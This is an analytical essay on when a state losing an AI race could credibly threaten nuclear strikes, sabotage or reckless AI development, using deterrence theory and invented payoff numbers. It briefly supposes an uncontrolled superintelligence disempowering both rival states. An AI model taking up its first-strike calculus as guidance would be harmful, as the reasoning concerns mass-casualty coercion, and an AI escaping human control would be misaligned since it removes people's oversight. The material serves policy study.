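# Credibility of catastrophic threats by states losing an AI race

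## Why a threat that harms its maker is hard to believe

Companies in several states, chiefly the United States and China, are building ever more capable AI, and many people in American government and industry describe the contest as a race. They see the goal as superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists think the first state to reach it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and to keep that position. A trailing state may not want to take that risk. It might demand that the leading state stop its most advanced project or share the results, and threaten to ruin them both if the leading state refuses.

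The trailing state could threaten to use nuclear weapons, to wreck resources that all sides need, or to push its own AI forward without the precautions that keep such systems under human control. Carrying out any of these threats would hurt the trailing state too, perhaps as badly as its rival, so the rival has reason to doubt that it would follow through.

A state would harm itself less by sabotaging a rival's AI project than by retaliating on a catastrophic scale. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage the project first. They propose a deterrence regime based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points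 out that retaliation was the core of the Cold War nuclear standoff but is not the core of MAIM. The threatened sabotage would itself disable the project. But *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, questions whether sabotage could deny a rival its progress. A trailing state that shares this doubt can only threaten punishment, and punishment on a catastrophic scale also harms the state that inflicts it.

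Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons both to doubt and to believe that a state would carry out such a threat. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they also think that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, rather than accept a rival's decisive strategic advantage. They think this is more likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed.

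### What a threat contains

A threat is a promise to harm someone who acts against the threatener's wishes. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, adds that a threat harms its maker only when it fails, because if the target gives in, the threatener has nothing to carry out. A state can therefore threaten acts that would harm it too much to carry out, as long as the target believes the threat.

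Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the threatener will act if defied. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) observed that this may depend on how much carrying out the threat would harm the threatener, and his later work is largely about ways to make such threats believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling borrows a character from a Joseph Conrad novel, a small chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives and walks past the London police unharmed. He keeps a charge in his jacket and a hand on the trigger. The police could easily overpower him, but he and everyone near him would die. He explains that he is protected by the police's belief that he would use the explosive, not by the explosive itself.

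Every threat also contains an assurance that the harm will not follow if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stand still only if he thinks he won't be shot when he does. People who worry about credibility tend to forget this assurance, and in an AI race it may be harder to provide than the threat of harm.

### Deterrence and compellence

A deterrent threat aims to keep the target from starting something, while a compellent threat aims to make the target stop or undo something. Schelling, who coined the term "compellence", thought it harder than deterrence. Most writers on strategy agree, mainly because the party making a compellent threat has to move first. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat and need do nothing more. A driver who wants to clear the road by threatening to ram the parked car has to go so fast that only the other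 driver can still prevent the crash.

A trip-wire can set off an explosion far out of proportion to what it guards, because a trip-wire that works is never triggered. But Schelling notes that a man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is hard to believe until he has thrown it, and by then the damage is done.

Compellence also needs a deadline. During the Cuban crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviets he was prepared to wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this exceedingly bad strategy, because the Soviets could have used the time to make their missiles operational. A state a few months from superintelligence would also benefit from delay.

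A threat that backs the demand "Stop your AI project" can be deterrent or compellent. It is deterrent if the trailing state sets a limit in advance, such as a training run of a certain size, and the leading state has not yet reached it. If the run is already under way, the leading state has to change what it is doing, and Schelling counted threats against something already in progress as partly compellent. A threat that backs the demand "Share what you have built" is always compellent.

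The trailing state would presumably prefer the deterrent version, but that version needs a red line that both sides can see. MIRI finds the red lines for AI development unclear and impossible to monitor. Such lines also invite salami tactics, in which a rival advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify the threatened response. Schelling contrasted spy-plane flights, where "none at all" is a perfectly clear demand, with subversion, which is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI research looks more like subversion in these respects.

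The leading state also needs assurance that the trailing state will not use a halt to overtake it, or come back in a year with a larger demand. Schelling wrote that when compliance stretches over time, as it must with a halt, the threatener needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage to hold the target to its word, or else a threat that it can renew. A state that can ruin everyone can renew its threat, but this also gives its rival reason to fear further demands. Slantchev concludes that in practice deterrence works best with threats and compellence with promises, so a trailing state that has something to offer in return for a halt would do well to offer it.

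### What a defied ruler would do

If the leading state refuses, the threat has failed, and the trailing state's ruler (the person or small group that decides, whose interests may differ from the country's) must choose whether to carry it out. On a scale where 100 is continued security and 0 is the destruction of the regime, L is the value to the ruler of losing the race and X is the value of carrying out the threat. A rational ruler carries out the threat only if X exceeds L. Having made the threat does not change this choice unless backing down would itself harm the ruler, in which case L includes that harm.

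Take some invented numbers. If losing the race would leave the regime alive but much diminished, L might be 30. If a nuclear strike would bring a devastating reply, X might be 2. The ruler would then back down, and the leading state, able to predict this, ignores the threat. Now suppose the ruler expects defeat to finish the regime, so L is 1. X is still 2, so a strike would still be a disaster, but the ruler would prefer it to losing. A leading state that knows both numbers should take the threat seriously.

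In backward induction, game theorists start with the last choice in a game, work out what the player would do there, and reason back to the first move. A set of plans is subgame perfect if every player would still want to follow its own plan from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. A set of plans that includes a threat its maker would rather not carry out is therefore not subgame perfect. Slantchev applies the method to a stylised Cuban crisis in which the United States blockades the island and the Soviets decide whether to run the blockade. In his version, letting the ships through would hurt the Americans more than fighting, so they would fight. The Soviets foresee this and don't run the blockade.

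The test compares two outcomes for the same ruler, not the harm to each side. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion succeeds, says a threat is stronger if the target would lose much more than the threatener. Slantchev sets out to disprove the common claim that a credible threat must have this property. Slantchev is more convincing on credibility, because a ruler with a low enough L can credibly threaten something that hurts both sides equally. A threat that does its maker little harm does keep X high, which is probably why the rule of thumb survives.

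For a nuclear threat, X depends mostly on whether the leading state has a secure second strike, the ability to answer any nuclear attack, however large, with a devastating one of its own. If it does, X is close to 0. The same ability makes ordinary nuclear deterrence believable. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), writes that a promise to answer a nuclear attack in kind is not hard to believe, because vengeance is enough of a motive. The American promise during the Cold War to answer a conventional attack on a place like West Berlin with nuclear weapons was harder to believe, because keeping it might have meant national suicide. A rival's AI project is an even weaker provocation than a conventional attack, since it kills nobody and takes no territory.

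*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Let D be the damage if the strike fails to disarm the enemy, and π the chance that it succeeds. Leaving aside a fixed cost, the prize must be worth more than D(1 − π)/π. If D is 100, the prize must exceed 100 when π is 50%, and 900 when π is 10%. A secure second strike pushes π towards zero, and then no prize is large enough. By contrast, in the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks), a state that holds back does not make a global catastrophe any less likely. D therefore drops out of the calculation, and even an enormous expected disaster deters no one. A trailing state that threatens ruin is in effect trying to restore the penalty by making the catastrophe depend on what the leading state does next.

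A state losing an AI race might keep the means to carry out a catastrophic threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks such a state could probably harden its nuclear forces well enough to preserve a second strike. Rendall and colleagues report the opposite worry, that superintelligence might find the submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence, but they also report doubts about whether it could beat the countermeasures.

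### How much belief is enough

In practice the leading state does not know X or L. It may also doubt that the trailing state's ruler is rational or in full control. So it has to estimate the probability, q, that the trailing state will carry out the threat.

If conceding counts as zero, a leading state that presses on gains G if the trailing state does not act and loses H if it does. If the trailing state acts with probability q, pressing on is worth (1 − q)G − qH on average. The leading state does better to concede when this value is negative, which happens when q exceeds G/(G+H).

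With G at 10 and H at 90, the threshold is 10%. If the harm is much worse, with H at 990, the threshold falls to 1%. A very large threat can therefore work even when the target thinks it is almost certainly a bluff. This is the main reason to take such threats seriously, and it explains why a state with a poor case might still make one.

However, q may be even lower. A catastrophe shared by both sides also gets worse for the threatener as it grows, so raising H usually lowers X, and q with it. In the example, the larger threat lowered the threshold tenfold, so it helps only if q falls by a smaller factor. If the leading state put the chance at 12% before and puts it at half a percent now, the trailing state has given up a threat that would have worked by escalating it.

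A bigger demand also raises the threshold. The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* retells an example of Daniel Ellsberg's, in which a bank robber threatens to blow up himself and the teller. The teller hands over the cash. When the robber notices more money and asks for that too, the teller refuses, though he believes the threat as much as before. A larger concession raises G and lowers H by the same amount. If the trailing state demands a full halt instead of inspections, and the leading state would lose 20 more by agreeing, G rises from 10 to 30, H falls from 90 to 70, and the threshold rises to 30%.

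Weak assurances also make threats less effective, especially the largest ones. Suppose the leading state sees a 5% chance that the catastrophe comes even if it concedes. The threshold rises from 10% to 14.5% in the first case and from 1% to about 6% in the second. An enormous threat therefore loses much of its advantage unless the target trusts the promise that conceding will prevent the catastrophe.

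### Ways to raise q

Ellsberg (1968) said in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, that threats have "a certain built-in implausibility". He listed four remedies: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). For a state losing an AI race, these remedies reduce to three broad strategies.

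One way to make such a threat believable is to create a risk that nobody fully controls. In this strategy, called brinkmanship, the ruler never has to choose the catastrophe, only to raise the chance of it until the other side gives way. Another way is to give up rational choice, by seeming mad or by handing the decision to a machine.

The remaining strategy keeps the ruler sane and in charge, and makes losing worse than acting. A ruler can do this with a forfeit, such as staking his position at home on not yielding, which lowers L. Burning bridges goes further by removing the option of yielding. Slantchev works through a crisis in which each side can escalate or back down. If both escalate, each loses 5; if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1; if neither does, nothing changes. Without any prior commitment, each side escalates one time in five in the outcome he thinks most realistic.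 Both escalate 4% of the time, and each expects to lose 0.2 on average. If one side visibly destroys its own way of retreat before the crisis starts, the other must choose between losing 1 and losing 5. It therefore backs down, and the first side gains 1.

A state that gives up its option to back down must do so visibly and irreversibly, and it should do so before its rival does. If the leading state has already made its project impossible to halt, a trailing state that commits itself to its threat only makes catastrophe certain. It is also hard to say how a government could make such a commitment irreversible. Schelling doubted that the Soviets would ever believe that Washington had left itself no way to reconsider and give them "one more chance", and a trailing state's ruler would face the same doubt.

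But a ruler may not need any such device. If losing the race means the end of the regime, L is close to 0 before the ruler burns or stakes anything, and even a very low X might exceed it.

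## Is losing an AI race existential for a regime?

The argument that a lost AI race would finish a regime has three premises. Winning must give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state must use that advantage to end rival regimes, and the trailing state's ruler must believe both things while he can still act on them. Let d be the chance, in the ruler's eyes, that the winner gets a decisive advantage, and u the chance that it then uses the advantage to destroy his regime. If he counts every other outcome as full security, losing the race is worth

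L = 100(1 − du).

L is low only if both chances are high. If a ruler is certain that AI brings total dominance but sees only a one in ten chance that the winner would use it against him, L is still 90. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's rivals might doubt whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would want to use it against them. The first two doubts lower d and the third lowers u.

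### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so d depends mostly on whether AI could take away their secure second strike. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Now its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and America's far larger forces have not made Kim Jong Un stop building weapons. The regime has survived despite losing nearly every economic and technological race.

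Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the states bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win an auction if it cares more about the outcome, and Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think AI might overturn this. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure would bring only subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly might come from sensors that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean, systems that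 locate every mobile launcher, a missile shield, or something nobody has thought of yet. They think superintelligence could speed up all military invention, so their argument doesn't depend on any one device.

In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said an attacker could try to destroy all the weapons at once, cut the links between the ruler and his forces, or shoot down whatever those forces launch in reply.

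Missile launchers on trucks are probably the easiest target. American satellites, aircraft and intercepts probably already produce more data than analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a recognition system. The system wouldn't need to locate each launcher exactly, because shrinking the search area by orders of magnitude would help a great deal. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, moving the launchers at night or under cloud, or driving them faster.

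Submarines are much harder to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers have to listen for low-frequency sound, which the sea distorts and shipping drowns out. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, and the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that it might detect tiny changes in water temperature or traces of a wake. The institute also expects AI to help submarines hide, for instance through drones that imitate a submarine's signature. Fearon relays a simpler suggestion to put the submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy can follow them. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses one submarine has probably gained nothing worthwhile.

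Cyberattacks on command networks would avoid the search. Fearon answers that states could disconnect these systems more rigorously from outside networks and rely on printed tables of random codes. A cyberattack would also disable a nuclear force only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

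Missile defence looks even less promising to him. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys are cheap, and a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. A state that feared its rival would build a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into that rival's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

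I think the sceptics' best argument is that an attacker would struggle to be confident in a disarming strike, because nobody can rehearse one against the real target. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the trailing state has 60 hidden launchers and submarines and that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 55%. At 99.9% for each target it is 94%, which still leaves a 6% chance of nuclear retaliation. A cyberattack on the command system, by contrast, might stop every weapon or none. That makes it a more plausible way to disarm a rival, but a president would have to risk American cities on software that nobody had tested against the real target. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming study by Coates also finds a decisive advantage unlikely, because so many technical conditions would have to hold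 before the expected damage from retaliation became bearable.

The sceptics' case is weaker on timing, because countermeasures work only if the defender builds them before it needs them. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. A network of sensors across the oceans would take years to build and everyone would see it, but rivals might not notice better analysis of data that a state already collects, and so might not know that they had to respond.

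A superintelligence might also disarm a nuclear power by methods nobody has imagined. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about how this could happen to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them, and argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon anticipates this objection and answers that if we may assume any capability at all, no policy makes sense, including racing, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Both points seem right, but neither gives a number for d. A fairly low d seems reasonable for a state with a well-run arsenal and years to adapt, and a much higher one if the leading state's AI improves drastically within months.

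However, nuclear weapons protect a regime better against invasion than against collapse. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with its arsenal intact. Fearon expects AI to improve influence campaigns that destroy trust in governments, though he worries more about small groups than about superpowers. A leading state that wanted to remove a rival regime might well prefer this method, since no single step would seem to the rival to be worth a nuclear war. A ruler who fears subversion could therefore have a high d even if he fully trusts his nuclear submarines to deter an invasion.

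The argument is also hard to use as an explanation of nuclear threats. If AI removes the trailing state's second-strike capability, that state can no longer punish its rival just when it has most reason to. A state that keeps the capability has less to fear from losing the race. A nuclear threat therefore requires a ruler to act on a forecast, before the leading state has the advantage he fears.

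### Why the winner's promise may not help

The leading state could promise to leave its rival alone, but it would have to keep that promise after becoming strong enough to break it without losing much. International relations scholars call this a commitment problem. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* lists it among the reasons states fight even when both would be better off with a settlement. Robert Powell (2006) showed that a large shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

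Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 by fighting, so each expects 40 from war. Both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. But next year, the leading state will have a 95% chance of winning. If they then settle according to their odds, the trailing state will get 5, so it would rather fight now. Both would prefer a deal that gives the trailing state 45 next year to a war today. The leading state would willingly promise this now, but it would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

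In this example, the trailing state prefers war if it expects its odds to fall by more than ten percentage points, because fighting does it 10 units of harm. Nuclear weapons make fighting much more harmful. If war does each side 60 units of harm, the trailing state's expected payoff from fighting today is −10, which is worse than a settlement that leaves it with nothing. Between nuclear powers, then, the commitment problem should lead to war only if the loser expects something worse than losing everything in dispute, which is why u matters so much.

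The best precedent for a low u is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which the United States did not use to destroy the Soviet Union. In Winter-Levy's account, American officials thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or a reputation as an aggressor. He adds that technological superiority did not let the United States impose its will on Vietnam or the Taliban. The precedent is imperfect, because attacking the Soviet Union would have meant a major war, whereas a decisive AI advantage would by definition make resistance hopeless. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

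A ruler in Beijing who fears for the regime could also cite what Americans say about AI. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration says it wants global AI dominance. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read case for racing. Rendall and colleagues think he assumed that Washington could either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules for AI safety or disarm and overthrow the Chinese regime with acceptable losses. None of this shows that an American president would try either.

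### How a leading state could raise L

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, a state that will soon have the advantage knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, but its rival does not. The state sends a signal, and the rival then either attacks, which lowers each side's payoff by c, or waits. If the rival waits, the state gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth V to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

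One kind of signal ties the state's hands by adding a penalty m for breaking its word. A public promise does this if voters or other governments would punish a lie. An aggressive state keeps the promise only if m is at least V. If dominance is worth 80 to it and the reputational penalty for lying is 10, it will make the promise and later break it. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concluded that public disapproval can make such assurances credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving an adversary if the deception succeeded, and foreign governments can punish only a state that still needs them.

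Sunk costs, which a state pays whatever it does later, are a worse signal of restraint. The expense of mobilising troops is an example. In an ordinary crisis such costs can show resolve, because a government that doesn't care much won't pay them. But an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to buy time until it has its advantage, so it will pay them too, and the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces.

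A state can also put down a deposit that it loses only if it breaks its word. For example, it could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then destroy the chips if the state attacked anyone. This is more promising than a speech, but it is hard to say how large a deposit would be enough, and a state with overwhelming military power might take it back.

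The strongest option is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the attack impossible instead of just less attractive. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, and missiles that disable themselves in a rival's airspace. Such a guarantee would be enough if the rival could be sure of it. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to rule out secret systems, and an AI that does useful science might invent a weapon that no guarantee covers. An AI system without dangerous abilities might also help build a successor that has them.

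Two more general problems apply to all of this. In what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The other is the type-shift problem, in which the government changes. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may come to want more once dominance is within reach. So even a rival that believes the president is sincere has reason to worry that the promise won't be kept.

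These problems are serious, and Patell and Guest concede that restraint probably can't fully reassure a ruler who is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to destroy him. They argue more convincingly that most rulers will be unsure, and that the leading state only has to keep them below the point at which they would rather attack. If d is 0.9 and restraint lowers u from 0.9 to 0.6, L rises from 19 to 46. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

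Restraint meant to reassure a rival can backfire, though. New rules for AI-designed weapons might persuade the rival that such weapons are close. If u falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but d rises from 0.5 to 0.9, L falls from 55 to 46, which is worse than before the rules.

It may be better to work on d directly, by not building things that would threaten a rival's second strike. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Horowitz (2026) gives another reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, arguing that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to use AI in their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. However, the leading state would be giving up part of the advantage it is racing for.

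### What Beijing and Moscow appear to believe

The third premise is about what rulers believe, and the public evidence mostly suggests that China's rulers are less alarmed than the argument requires. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. But they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

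Chinese officials have been clearer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control them. That agreement deals with the danger of accidents, not the danger of losing an AI race.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The different names might mean that China takes the subject seriously without sharing the American picture of a race to superintelligence, or they might just reflect diplomatic habit.

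Chinese analysts may still see American companies as a threat from the American state. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. According to the study, the military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

There is less evidence about Russia. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which sounds like the first premise, but he was talking about AI in general, years before superintelligence was widely expected soon. Russia's actions are better evidence. Besides developing Poseidon, it has reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack cuts off the country's rulers. The Modern War Institute takes Poseidon partly as a sign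 that Moscow still worries about the credibility of its deterrent. So Russia does seem to fear losing its second strike, and it started guarding against that loss long before AI could cause it, much as Fearon would predict.

None of this is a public claim by either government that losing the AI race would end the regime. A ruler might believe that without saying so. But a ruler who wanted others to believe a catastrophic threat would have good reason to make the claim publicly, so its absence is some evidence that neither government is preparing such a threat now.

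These beliefs could change quickly, but perhaps not at the right moment. In 1949 American weather aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and the Modern War Institute expects governments to recognise it gradually, perhaps only after it has arrived. By then the trailing state's ruler might have no time left to act.

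A ruler could also be alarmed too early. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that rulers act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A false report that the leading state was about to neutralise its rival's deterrent could therefore do as much harm as a true one. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state that believes it is about to lose its deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. So even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, a frightened ruler may not act as he expects.

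### Putting numbers on L

A sceptical ruler might put the chance of a decisive advantage (d) at 0.5 and the chance that the winner would use it to destroy his regime (u) at 0.4. His L is then 100(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 80. An alarmed ruler who puts both chances at 0.9 has an L of 19. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured d or u for any real ruler.

| | d | u | L |
|---|---|---|---|
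| Sceptic | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Alarmed ruler | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 |
| Near-certain ruler | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 |

By the earlier test, even the alarmed ruler would not launch a nuclear strike that he valued at 2. L falls to 2 only if both chances are about 0.99, which means he must be almost sure that AI will make his rival invincible and almost sure that the rival will destroy him. It's hard to see how he could be that sure about a technology that does not exist yet.

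The formula may overstate L, because it treats survival after a lost race as full security. Suppose a regime that survives as a weak and dependent power is worth only 60 to its ruler. The sceptic's L then falls to 48 and the alarmed ruler's to about 11. Both values are still well above 2. But a threat that left the ruler a real chance of survival might have an X of 15 or 20, and the alarmed ruler could rationally prefer to carry it out.

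### The ruler's stake and the country's

On this scale 0 is the destruction of the regime, which need not ruin the country. A lost race might bring a new government and leave most of the population alive, perhaps even better off. A nuclear war would ruin the country along with the regime. A ruler who cares about his country, his family or his own life may think this worse than a defeat that ends only his rule, in which case X is below 0. L can't fall below 0, so he would not prefer the war however much he feared losing.

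The ruler would need other people to carry out the order. Generals and officials can often survive a change of regime, so they may have much less reason than the ruler to prevent one. The leading state could try to widen this gap by promising them safety. It could also raise the ruler's L by offering him safe exile, if he believed the offer.

But a ruler's interests can also make him more reckless than his country would want. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), George Downs and David Rocke modelled a ruler who expects to lose office if a war ends badly. Suppose that continuing the war gives a 20% chance of rescue and an 80% chance of a much worse defeat. Stopping might be far better for the country. But the ruler loses what he cares about if he stops, so a worse defeat would do him little further harm and he may as well continue.

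Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) argues that what rulers risk by losing a war depends on their type of regime. Highly repressive regimes can usually survive a modest defeat, and democratic politicians lose office but keep their lives and freedom. The rulers of regimes in between risk prison, exile or death even after a modest defeat, and a disastrous one can hardly make things worse for them. The book's main example is Germany in the First World War, whose rulers turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 despite the risk of bringing in the United States. China and Russia today look closer to the highly repressive regimes. If so, their rulers could probably survive coming second in AI, as long as the loss was modest and the police and army stayed loyal.

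This research makes some desperate acts more believable, but only those that might save the ruler. He might be drawn to a crisis in which the rival could back down, or to a last reckless sprint to catch up. A nuclear strike on a state that can still retaliate would have almost no chance of saving him. When Soviet hardliners saw their state collapsing in August 1991, they gambled on a coup rather than a nuclear strike, even though they had thousands of nuclear weapons.

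## Threatening a deliberate nuclear strike

A ruler who launches a nuclear strike to avoid losing an AI race needs it to stop the rival's project, and he needs the rival not to destroy his country in reply. Let s be the chance that the strike stops the rival and r the chance of ruinous retaliation. Retaliation ends the regime and is worth 0. Without retaliation, the ruler gets full security (100) if the strike works. If it fails, he loses the race anyway and is left with L. The strike is therefore worth

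X = (1 − r)[100s + (1 − s)L].

If r is 0.5 and s is 0.6, striking beats losing only when L is below 37.5. The alarmed ruler, whose L is 19, values the strike at about 34 and would launch it. The sceptic would not launch it, because they value the strike at 46 and their L is 80.

An r of 0.5 is generous to the attacker, because it means that a nuclear power struck on its own soil would forgo ruinous retaliation half the time. The alarmed ruler would hold back if he put r above about 0.72. At 0.9, striking is worthwhile only for a ruler whose L is below about 6, and at 0.99 only for one whose L is below 1. In the formula, a successful strike also brings full security, although it would actually leave the ruler facing a furious rival that still had nuclear weapons.

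A strike that can't stop the rival is worth even less. In that case s is 0 and X is (1 − r)L, which is less than L whenever retaliation is possible and the ruler still has something to lose. A threat to strike purely as punishment is therefore hard to believe at almost any L. A leading state that receives a nuclear threat should first ask whether the strike would work.

The leading state doesn't know whether the ruler it faces is alarmed enough to strike. Suppose it puts the chance at 15% and is sure that he would otherwise back down, so that q is 15%. A leading state with 10 to gain and 90 to lose should then concede, because q exceeds its threshold of 10%.

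### A ruler who puts his country first

For a ruler who thinks national ruin worse than the loss of his regime, the calculation changes. If he values national ruin at −100, the strike is worth

X = (1 − r)[100s + (1 − s)L] − 100r.

At the same odds as before, this comes to 0.2L − 20, which is less than L for every L from 0 to 100. Even a ruler who was certain that defeat would end his regime would strike only if r were below about 0.38. This result does not depend on the exact value of −100, since at the original odds no ruler who puts national ruin at −60 or lower would strike to save his regime.

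A deliberate nuclear threat is most believable from a ruler who cares more about his regime than about the people he governs, and such a ruler gains by letting others see his priorities. At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in 1957, Mao Zedong said that if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. Outsiders could not tell whether he meant it, which probably helped him. A ruler who presents himself as the guardian of his nation finds it harder to give the same impression.

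A patriotic ruler might still strike if he feared the rival's AI more than the rival itself. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both China and the United States. Losing the race could then ruin the country as well as the regime, and L could fall below 0. At the odds above, the patriotic ruler strikes if L is below −25. Suppose he values an ordinary defeat at 19 and an AI catastrophe at −100. He would then strike only if he thought a catastrophe at least 37% likely.

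But this ruler also has reason to fear his own AI project, which makes him easier to bargain with. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own. Root (2026) reaches a similar result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a series of formal games. When he adds cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control, conditions for cooperation can appear.

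### When a strike would make sense

L and s both change during a race, leaving little time in which a threat would be believable. Early on, the leading state's AI depends on a few large data centres and the trailing state's arsenal is intact, so s is fairly high, but the danger still looks speculative. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

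The danger is plain late in the race, but by then the leading state may be able to find the trailing state's missiles, shoot them down, or run its AI in too many places to destroy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that an attack has to come before superintelligence exists.

Some invented numbers, with r at 0.5 throughout, show the effect.

| Stage | L | s | X | Better choice |
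|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 0.60 | 46 | Wait |
| Middle | 25 | 0.50 | 31 | Strike |
| Late | 5 | 0.02 | 3 | Accept defeat |

The middle stage may be short or may not happen at all. Delaney notes that if AI improves too fast, China could fail to notice the change until it is too late, and if AI improves too slowly, the United States may never get a decisive lead. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

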